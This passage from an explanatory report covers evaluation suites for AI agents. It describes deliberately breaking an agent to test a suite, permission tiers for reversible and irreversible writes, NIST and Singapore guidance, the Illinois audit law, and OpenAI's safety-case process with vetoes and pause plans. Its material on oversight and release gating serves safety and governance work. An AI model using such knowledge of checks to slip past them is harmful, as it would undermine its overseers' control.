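Comparing two versions of an agent requires the least from a suite, because many of the suite's faults affect both versions alike. If both versions fail a broken task, that task doesn't change which one scores higher. But the suite has to be able to detect the kind of change the team is worried about.

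*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) checks this by breaking an agent on purpose. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the researchers reversed the rule for transferring customers to a human in one version and removed the tool for exchanging delivered items in another. None of the generated scenarios they ran mentioned the exchange tool in its grading criteria. On 99 transcripts from those scenarios, a model grader and coded checks agreed 74% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.09, barely better than chance. A team can test its own suite the same way, and if removing a tool or reversing a rule hardly moves the score, it has reason to distrust the suite.

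#### Releasing a read-only agent

A read-only agent can still do harm by giving someone a wrong answer or another customer's address. The suite should compare the agent's statements with the records and include cases where users ask for data they shouldn't see. A separate test should confirm that the agent's credentials can't write.

A good suite can support much of this decision, because a person reads the answer before anything changes. That no longer holds if the shop connects the agent's answers to software that issues refunds automatically. The agent then effectively has write access, even though none of its own tools can change a record.

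#### Allowing reversible writes

For reversible writes, the suite should include repeated trials, tasks with tempting mistakes and graders that check the whole end state. The company also needs a way to notice errors before the undo period ends. The shop could hold each exchange for a few hours before shipping, while code checks that the order, item and charge match. It could also start with a small rollout and widen it as it learns how often staff have to reverse the agent's changes.

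Staff must be able to undo failures at the scale they are likely to occur. Reversing one wrong exchange is easy, but if a faulty prompt causes 400 in an afternoon, staff need a way to find and reverse them all without disturbing the correct ones.

#### Allowing irreversible writes

A team should first check whether it can make an agent's irreversible actions reversible. For example, it can queue emails for ten minutes, hold refunds overnight or hide a record before deleting it. For actions that stay irreversible, the size of the harm from a failure matters as much as the failure rate.

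Suppose a shop limits each refund to $50 and its agent has completed 3,000 varied trials without issuing a wrong refund. By the rule of three, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000, which puts the average loss below five cents per refund. A passing suite is then good evidence for letting the agent issue refunds, as long as live refunds resemble the tested ones and the shop also limits how many the agent can issue in a day.

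A passing suite can't justify letting an agent permanently delete the customer database, because testing can't establish a low enough failure rate. Either the agent shouldn't have that permission, or someone with the full context should approve each deletion. Evals can still show whether the agent's proposals are worth a reviewer's time.

### What outside bodies ask for

Official guidance on evals is still mostly voluntary and unfinished. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to evaluating language models and agents, with practices for setting objectives, running evaluations and reporting results. NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have published a final version.

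In August, NIST released another draft, on designing evaluations for a particular organisation. According to the US standards institute ANSI (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method that organisations can apply to agents and other systems. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. NIST tested the publication's methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which involved agents acting on live systems.

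Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly leaves out agent evals and the interpretation of results. It refers readers to NIST's draft, METR, and Rabanser and colleagues on the difficulties specific to agents. An organization that followed all this guidance would report its scores more carefully but would still have to work out for itself which decisions they support.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, though only of the largest developers of advanced models. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations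 on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary.

The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as checking companies against their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The law wouldn't require anyone to audit the evals of a shop that builds a support agent on the developer's model.

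OpenAI has proposed safety cases, which older safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An eval result can be evidence in that argument, but the developer has to explain why it supports the conclusion. The shop would have to defend each of the five premises as well as report the score.

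OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, not to customers' agents. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and says developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases as a process.

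Under the proposal, a colleague must write a dissenting assessment, the training team must respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all related training. An ordinary release gate has no such rule, so if the shop discovers a week after release that its grader never checked the older order, the agent keeps its permissions unless somebody thinks to withdraw them.
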